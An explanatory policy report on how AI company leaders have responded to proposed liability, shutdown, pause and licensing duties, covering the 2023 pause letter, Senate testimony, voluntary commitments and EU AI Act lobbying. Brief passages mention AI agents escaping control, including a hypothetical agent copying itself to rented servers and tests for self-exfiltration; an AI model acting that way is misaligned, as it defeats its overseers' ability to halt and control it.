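# AI executives' willingness to accept binding liability, shutdown and pause obligations

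## What a binding obligation is, and what a company's stance on one can show

A binding obligation is a duty that a court or public authority can enforce against an unwilling company. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have proposed such duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause. Others would require it to be able to shut a model down, wait before building a stronger one, or withhold a model that a government agency had judged unsafe. These companies' leaders have supported some of the proposals, worked to weaken others and fought several outright. Many of them have also warned that their own technology could cause a catastrophe, and people disagree about whether someone who means that warning would respond to these proposals this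 way.

Six leaders recur in this report. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and led Google DeepMind until August 2026. Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reports that he then moved to a chairman's post and became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta. Elon Musk owns xAI, which some recent press reports call SpaceXAI. Arthur Mensch heads Mistral AI, a French company known for open-weight models. Developers publish the parameters of such models for anyone to run and cannot recall them afterward.

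Several AI executives have said publicly that the danger is grave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Altman warned the same month that humans could lose control of the future to AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Hassabis and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down, each in a sentence or less, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Zuckerberg did not join them, writing that each lab should set its own safe pace and that labs already face "significant liability", according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

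### The kinds of obligation

If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, lawyers would call this downstream misuse, because a user did the harm with a developer's model. The liability rule determines whether the developer owes the hospital anything.

Under negligence, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible developer would take, and that this failure caused the harm. American courts sometimes use Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $1 million misuse test would have cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. The test would have reduced the expected loss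 by $5 million, so the developer was negligent to skip it. If the test had cost $10 million, skipping it would have been reasonable and the hospital would bear its own loss.

Strict liability removes that inquiry. The hospital only has to show that the model caused the harm, and the developer pays in both versions of the example. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives.

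Amodei's stated position in November 2026 favored negligence liability. In a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei held that AI companies should answer for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, with responsibility divided by fault. He also rejected a liability shield, which protects a developer from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, and held that a company that complies with an AI statute should still be open to a lawsuit.

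Liability of either sort works by threatening a company with damages, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer would lose no more from a disaster that costs ten times its total worth than from one that costs exactly its worth, and after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to sue. This is the main reason some legislators want more than liability, and executives also disagree about whether liability is enough. Zuckerberg treats the risk of lawsuits, together with competition, as a reason to expect safe behaviour, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

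Pre-harm enforcement is one such addition. For example, a developer might promise in a legally required safety plan to test every new model for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. If it skipped the test once, an attorney general could fine it even though the model had hurt nobody.

A shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to halt its model in an emergency. For example, if an agent under test begins copying itself to rented servers, the engineers must be able to halt every copy the company controls. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required such a capability, which it called "full shutdown." The requirement's limit to copies under the developer's control matters because once a company publishes a model's weights, copies run on computers the company doesn't control.

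Blocking authority lets the government decide whether a model can be released. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared it to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. He proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. If testers found that a new model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, an agency could keep it off the market even if the company disputed the finding. Under a shutdown duty, the company makes that judgment, at least initially.

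A pause obligation is a duty to stop or delay development for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. It could drop that wait with some loss of reputation but no fine, whereas a company that cut short a wait required by statute would be breaking the law.

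Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines which state duties remain in force but is not itself a duty. Suppose a state gives developers three days to report a dangerous incident and Congress then passes a law giving them fifteen. If the federal rule is a floor, companies in that state still have three days, but if it is a ceiling, they have fifteen and the state cannot shorten the deadline. Congress can also displace state law without replacing it. Amodei wrote in November that a federal bill should primarily be a floor.

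### Whose position it is

On 30 November 2026 Altman posted on X that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, needs limits on how smart it can get relative to people. He called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) includes the full post. The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI itself. It goes further than Altman's post by proposing that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It also commits OpenAI to publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes this, but the text cites no bill and no body that would enforce the limits, so it remains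 a voluntary commitment.

Amodei's personal views are harder to separate from Anthropic's position. He publishes on a personal website, but he uses "we" to mean Anthropic, and the company released a legislative proposal alongside his June essay.

A company's letter to a legislator about a numbered bill is usually better evidence of its position than anything its chief executive says on stage. People with authority to commit the firm have approved the letter, and it states whether the company supports the bill, opposes it or wants amendments. Many companies also pay dues to trade groups that lobby in their own name, and a member can stay silent on a bill, or even praise it, while its group works against it. Membership alone does not prove that a firm agrees with every position its group takes, though a firm that objects can say so or leave. Federal disclosure reports are of limited help because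 lobbyists must list the bills they worked on and the money they received, but not which side they took.

Donations to political committees are an even less direct sign of a policy position. These committees raise money to elect or defeat candidates, and a super PAC may take unlimited sums as long as it spends them independently of the candidates. The donor may be a company or an executive spending their own money. An executive's donation is evidence about the executive, and is evidence about the company only if there is reason to think the company backed it.

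### Revealed preference and costly signals

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. He proposed that an observer can learn what people prefer from what they choose when they have other options, without relying on what they say. By this reasoning, an executive who lobbies against a shutdown duty reveals a preference for a world without that duty, but not the reason for it. The executive may think the danger is overblown, or that it is real but the bill is badly drafted.

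The meaning of a company's stance also depends on the options it had. An executive who fears AI might most prefer a rule that binds every developer, and might prefer no rule to one that binds only the most careful developer, since the others would then take the lead. That executive will refuse to stop alone but support a law that stops everyone. Refusing to pause unilaterally is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. Opposing an enforceable rule that covers all competitors is stronger evidence, though the executive can reply, as several do, that the rule would miss foreign competitors. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* likewise attributes the gap between developers' fears and their actions to structural causes: power over the technology has moved into private hands, most states are wary of regulating for fear of driving innovation abroad, and global processes do not work well.

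A costly signal is an act that gives observers evidence of a person's beliefs because someone without those beliefs would be unlikely to accept the burden it imposes. Scholars of war have long used the idea. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a government cannot show it is resolved to fight by announcing it, since a bluffing government would announce the same thing. It has to do something that a bluffer would find too burdensome.

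An invented example shows how much an observer can learn from such an act. In a group of 200 executives, 100 believe the danger is serious and 100 do not, so a randomly chosen executive has a 50% chance of being a believer. If 90 believers and 80 non-believers make an easy gesture, such as a speech about responsibility, an executive who makes it has a 90/170 chance of being a believer, or about 53%. The observer has learned almost nothing from the gesture. If 40 believers but only 10 non-believers accept a burdensome rule, then 80% of the 50 who accept it are believers, compared with 40% of the 150 who oppose it.

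| Act (invented numbers) | Believers who do it | Non-believers who do it | Chance of belief after the act | Chance of belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cheap gesture | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Accepting a costly rule | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Accepting a rule that hurts rivals more | 40% | 35% | 53% | 48% |

Accepting the costly rule raises the estimate by thirty points, while opposing it lowers the estimate by only ten, because most believers in this example also oppose it. Treating an executive's opposition to a single bill as proof of bad faith assumes that nearly all believers would have accepted it, which is usually the point in dispute. The bottom row represents the accusation of regulatory capture. If a rule helps the leading firm by burdening its competitors, non-believers will accept it too, and acceptance is no more informative than a speech. The result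 also depends on the observer's initial estimate, since seeing the costly rule accepted moves an observer who starts at 20% to 50% and one who starts at 80% to 94%. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about the executive.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is the best-known warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories agree that reducing that risk should be a global priority, but signing does not oblige them to do anything.

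What companies have done since costs more, in different ways. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, and recent conduct offers a rough match for each:

- Tying hands means making a public promise that is embarrassing to break. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.
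- Sunk costs are gone once the company has paid them. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost". Both descriptions come from the companies themselves.
- Instalment costs fall due later and keep falling due. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. By thezvi's account they have since held some of that access back, partly to protect trade secrets. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had predicted something similar for voluntary information-sharing with the government, which it expected to fall short as the costs of openness rose.
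- Reducible costs are ones the company can earn back. Research into how models work internally is a safety expense that may also produce better models.

CSET researchers also caution that companies may think about these costs differently from governments in all four cases. A six-week delay that looks like a sacrifice from outside might be one the company needed anyway.

### Five questions to ask of a position

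1. Does the rule bind the speaker? An executive whose models fall below a bill's size threshold gives up nothing by praising the bill, and a ban on publishing weights is painless for a company that never publishes them. Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators does apply to Anthropic, which made it in the same essay that called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

2. What would it cost, after subtracting what the speaker gains? Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its 14-day wait, in the Reuters report that Parekh relayed. One morning's price proves little, but it is a reason not to take the word "sacrifice" on trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same doubt about Amodei's September essay, which appeared while Anthropic was, in his judgment, winning the race and preparing to list its shares. A firm in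 front gives up a great deal if it slows alone. If everybody slows together it may keep its lead.

3. How likely was the rule to pass when the support was given? Support costs roughly the price of the rule multiplied by its chance of becoming law. A rule that would cost a company $1 billion but has a 2% chance of passing costs $20 million in expectation (invented figures again), which good publicity might well repay. When the chief executives endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A mandatory federal slowdown was then a fairly safe thing to be in favour of.

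4. Was the support for a specific text? Musk's whole initial reply to Amodei was "Dario is right", which, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out, outlines no policy. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much smaller thing than Amodei had asked for. Support for a numbered bill leaves less room for this sort of revision, although the bill itself can change after a company endorses it.

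5. Did lobbying match the statement? In June Amodei wrote that Anthropic intended to provide "substantial financial backing" for its legislative proposals, a claim that later spending can bear out or contradict. The comparison has to be between the same dates and the same draft. A company that publicly welcomes a bill in March may have spent February asking for amendments that removed its penalties, and in that case it welcomed a different bill from the one its lobbyists first met.

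## The 2023 pause letter, calls for licensing and the first voluntary commitments

The best-known early demand for a binding limit on frontier developers was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute is a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter said governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", which would have made the pause mandatory.

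During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law that sets a much stricter standard than reasonable care. The signatories also wanted new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes, but they did not say whether developers would be liable only if they were at fault. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover AI research in general or products already on sale.

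A month before the letter, OpenAI had written that labs might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced labs might need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories quoted this and replied that the point had arrived.

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune covered it on 29 March, and the count later passed 31,000. The signatories included Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg did not sign.

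Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from extending its lead while leaving a newcomer free to catch up. xAI's first model, Grok, came out that November and was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account, so the pause would not have prevented it. Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI, and he may well have meant what he signed. But signing required no sacrifice and could have helped him, so it is weak evidence of what he would give up.

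### How the companies answered

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its report. In April Altman told an audience at MIT that the letter lacked technical nuance about where to pause. He gave a fuller answer under oath on 16 May, when a Senate subcommittee questioned him, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

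Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether he would halt development for six months or longer. Altman replied that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He said a model should have to pass audits, safety standards and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), regardless of the date. He asked whether everyone would stop for another six months after the first six. He expected that OpenAI would at times find something it didn't understand and would "need to take a pause", but he saw no reason for one yet.

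He also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If so, the pause would barely have changed OpenAI's schedule, so his objection looks less like an excuse to avoid a delay. The pause would still have reduced OpenAI's lead, since rivals could have gone on training up to GPT-4's level. His complaint had substance because the letter set a minimum length but left the conditions for resuming vague, whereas the institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence set conditions for lifting the ban.

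Amodei and Hassabis are harder to assess because neither campaigned publicly for or against the moratorium. Three and a half years later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

Hardly anyone at the hearing expected a pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, warned that the rest of the world would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was pausing. Marcus said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally", as a way to draw attention to the problem, and agreed that a pause was unrealistic. He would have let research continue but delayed releases to 100 million people until developers had made a good safety case. A chief executive therefore risked little in Washington by either signing the letter or refusing to endorse it.

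### Altman's proposal for a licensing agency

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) offered an alternative. He suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities, along with incentives to comply. Licensing could be a much heavier burden than registration, because the government can refuse a licence, while registration might only mean telling the government that a model exists. He also proposed testing by the company and by outsiders before release, publication of the results, and safety standards that experts would keep up to date.

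He went further when senators questioned him. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they ruled for a day, and Altman gave these:

- a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and take licences away;
- specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers;
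- audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. Altman said that this should clearly be one of its powers, which meant he supported blocking authority three years before Amodei proposed his own version.

The licensing power would have covered fewer models than the exchange with Graham suggests. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on where the line would fall, Altman said computing power would be the easiest measure but he preferred to test capabilities. He gave two examples: a model that can manipulate people's behaviour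 or beliefs, and one that can help create new biological agents. Under that approach, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4 without a licence as long as the model stayed below the line.

Altman told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that startups and open-source projects needed room. Marcus then warned Welch of regulatory capture. Altman's plan would have exempted a small company until it tried to build a frontier model, when it would have needed the licence its established rivals already held. Altman also told Booker that having few companies at the frontier brought both benefits and dangers, one benefit being that regulators would have fewer to watch.

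Altman was much vaguer about who should pay for harm. He left liability out of his written statement. Senator Richard Durbin asked what Congress should learn from Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman said he did not yet know the right answer. He added that companies like his bore a lot of responsibility, but so did users and the businesses that build on the models.

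Graham then asked whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company under existing law. Altman called this "beyond my area of legal expertise", though he accepted that companies needed clear responsibility and said OpenAI was not claiming protection like Section 230. Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to go to court. Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" When Hawley explained that no federal law guaranteed that right, Altman agreed that clearer laws would be good but did not endorse the proposal.

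Altman gave up a possible protection by disclaiming Section 230 under oath, since Marcus told the same hearing that nobody knew for certain whether it covered generative AI. But Altman never chose between negligence and strict liability, and he never said who pays when a user does the damage. The hospital in the earlier example of downstream misuse could not tell from his answers whether it could recover its losses. Montgomery did name a standard, saying IBM wanted liability to depend on reasonable care. She also told Graham that no new agency was needed, because IBM preferred that existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI.

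The evidence that Altman's testimony was sincere is mixed. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI who sat next to him, volunteered that Altman's fear was "very apparent physically." Altman also testified that he held no equity in OpenAI, which removed one obvious motive, though he still had a chief executive's interest in the company's success. But no bill yet defined the agency he supported, and Congress did not create it that year or the next. Blumenthal thought the witnesses were genuine, but he had heard other industries say, "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules." Within days of the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act.

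On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. It placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war but contained no policy proposals.

### The White House commitments

The White House obtained something more specific in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The fullest study of the results is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. By their summary, the companies promised to:

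1. red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for dangers including biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack and harm to society;
2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own staff;
4. pay or otherwise reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities;
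5. develop watermarks or similar ways to show that AI made a sound or an image;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
7. research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy, and empower the staff who work on them;
8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help workers and students to benefit from it.

The White House attached no penalty to the 2023 voluntary commitments and set up nothing to monitor whether companies kept them. The signatories presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

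The companies also promised less than the list suggests. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it didn't cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to models stronger than the company's own best one. The first of the eight promises was to look for dangers, but none specified a finding that would stop a release.

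### How far companies kept them

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. They counted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

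The average score was 53.3%. The table gives the six highest-scoring companies and the lowest. The last column is out of three because the researchers used three indicators for the security of model weights.

| Company | Indicators met, of 30 | Score | Model-weight security, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | 2 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | 2 |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | 1 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | 2 |
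| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | 1 |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | 0 |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | 0 |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure fits the rest of their data, in which three companies met two indicators and two companies met one, for a total of eight out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

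A score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a firm with excellent security has a reason not to describe its measures. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret. The security commitment covered unreleased weights, but the researchers graded each company on its flagship model, and Meta had published its flagship's weights.

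High marks can also mislead. Fourteen companies scored 100% on watermarking, several because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the child-protection point because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which the researchers attributed to market forces, since a company has to describe a product to sell it.

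Companies did worse on promises that offered less commercial reward. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only ones to show red teaming for every risk on the list. Eight companies provided no evidence that they reward outsiders who report flaws.

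The companies whose leaders talk most about catastrophe scored near the top, which counts slightly in their favour. It would count for more if the study could separate what companies did from what they disclosed, or show what each company would have done without the commitments. The researchers recommended that companies report on this point. Their evidence stops at the end of 2024, so the scores don't show how any company behaves in 2026. xAI and Mistral have no score because they never signed.

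### The promise at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came closer to a pause obligation. Britain and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 at a summit in Seoul. The 16 participating companies included those of all six leaders in this report (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral), as well as Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

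Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, such as misuse by criminals, and at what level it would consider them intolerable. According to the UK government's press release, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Because the promise covers development, a company might have to abandon a model during training.

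But each company sets its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose a developer's framework rules out any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and tests show that its new model can. The developer adds a filter that blocks such questions, decides that the filter works, and releases the model. An outside scientist who thinks the filter is easy to evade cannot force the company to withdraw the model. The company can also rewrite its framework before the next release, and Anthropic loosened its pause pledge in February 2026. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, accordingly lists the text as not enacted.

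There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep unenforced promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". On the day of the Seoul announcement, the Council of the European Union gave final approval to the AI Act, which imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models.

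## Lobbying over the EU's rules for general-purpose models

Companies lobbied over the EU's AI Act throughout its three years of negotiation. Journalists and campaign groups later used freedom-of-information requests to obtain some of the meeting records and position papers, so outsiders can compare what developers requested in private with what their leaders said in public.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, exam grading and credit scoring, and placing few duties on the rest. GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI had released the year before, did not fit this scheme. *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that European product-safety law depends on a product's intended purpose, but a foundation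 model (a large model on which other companies build applications) has countless purposes, many of which its developers did not foresee.

Google and Microsoft lobbied for the EU to put the high-risk duties on companies that choose how a general-purpose model is used. If a bank built a loan-scoring tool on GPT-3, for example, the duties would fall on the bank. Legislators could instead put them on OpenAI, which knows how it trained the model and would then carry those duties for every customer, or write separate duties for companies that make models.

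### OpenAI's white paper and Altman's warning

OpenAI took the same side, according to Commission records reported in TIME (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source who was not authorised to speak publicly said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

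In September 2022 the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper. (The Council represents the member governments and shares lawmaking power with the European Parliament.) OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It made four main requests:

- The law should not class all general-purpose systems as high-risk.
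- Legislators should drop an amendment that would have given that label to systems producing text or images that people could mistake for human work. A duty to label AI output would be enough.
- The law should exempt modest help with hiring and teaching, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to edit.
- Developers should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment.

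The request about updates has an obvious safety rationale. The others would mainly have reduced OpenAI's obligations. The company defended them by describing precautions it already took, such as refusing to generate images of specific individuals. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now objected that OpenAI boasted about these measures but refused to let legislators make them a legal minimum. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

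TIME contrasted the white paper with Altman's public calls for regulation. Altman's licensing proposal was meant for models far more capable than GPT-3, which reduces the contradiction. But in 2022 OpenAI asked for lighter duties without proposing binding replacements. It later supported a separate legal category for foundation models, according to its spokesperson.

On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said publicly in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft, chiefly of the high-risk category, though he also called the law "not inherently flawed". He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", according to Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the law, replied that legislators would not let him blackmail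 them, according to The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023). On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

The Decoder thought Altman had stated the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a country's laws has to leave, and doubted that OpenAI would ever choose to lose more than 500 million potential customers to Google. If so, the remark was barely a threat. Altman retracted the remark but not the underlying objection, which OpenAI had been making privately for nearly a year.

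### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with binding duties for every maker of a foundation model. These included assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data.

Mensch opposed regulating models at all. At a conference that October he compared Mistral's models to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware, and said developers should make their applications safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). In a statement on 16 November, which the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, he argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language, and said of language models that "nothing in their behaviour" justified treating them differently.

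Two days later, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which placed the risk in applications of AI "rather than in the technology itself". For foundation models, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". A developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's size, intended use, known limits and safety tests. A new body could check the cards, but nobody would face a penalty at first. Authorities could create penalties only after an observation period in which developers had repeatedly broken the code without correcting the problem, and after a further assessment of how best to respond.

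The governments also rejected stricter rules for only the largest developers, although they wanted to help smaller European firms. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that customers would place less trust in firms that the rules did not cover.

The European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had good access to their governments. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) noted that Cédric O, who led Mistral's lobbying, had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022, and that the German government championed Aleph Alpha, a language-model company with funding from SAP and Bosch. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that Mistral had opened a lobbying office and that both start-ups had pressured their governments.

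Parliament refused to give way. Axel Voss, a German MEP, wrote that it could not accept the proposal, and that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which Parliament was already asking for. A group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Agnès Callamard, who heads Amnesty International, urged the three governments not to give in to industry's claims about innovation.

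Critics also disputed Mensch's analogy. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the model itself a product. The legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog (2023) added that a security flaw in a model spreads to the applications other companies build on it. The bank in the earlier example could test its loan tool thoroughly and still be unable to repair GPT-3. Mensch's claim that application developers should be responsible for safety is much weaker for risks they cannot see or fix.

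Mensch, though, appears more sincere than some of his critics allow. He said publicly that language models did not justify new rules, and his company lobbied accordingly. His opposition is evidence of what he believed about the danger, and nothing about it suggests that he was more afraid than he admitted.

### What became law

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must now write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content.

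Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for harm on a very large scale, have further duties. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about twelve days. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also add models below the threshold. Mistral's only released model at the time of the joint paper was almost certainly far below the threshold.

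These developers must test their models, including by red teaming, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. They must do this even if they publish the models' weights, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum that news reports sometimes quote applies to banned uses of AI. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It has less power to block models than a regulator would have under Altman's licensing plan, because developers in the EU decide for themselves whether to release a model, and the Commission can intervene if it finds a problem.

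| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose systems | OpenAI, 2022 | Granted, with separate duties for models |
| No high-risk label for text or images that pass as human work | OpenAI, 2022 | Granted, with a labelling duty |
| Exemption for AI that only assists a human decision | OpenAI, 2022 | Largely granted |
| Codes of conduct in place of binding rules for models | France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Refused |
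| No stricter tier for the largest models | France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Refused |
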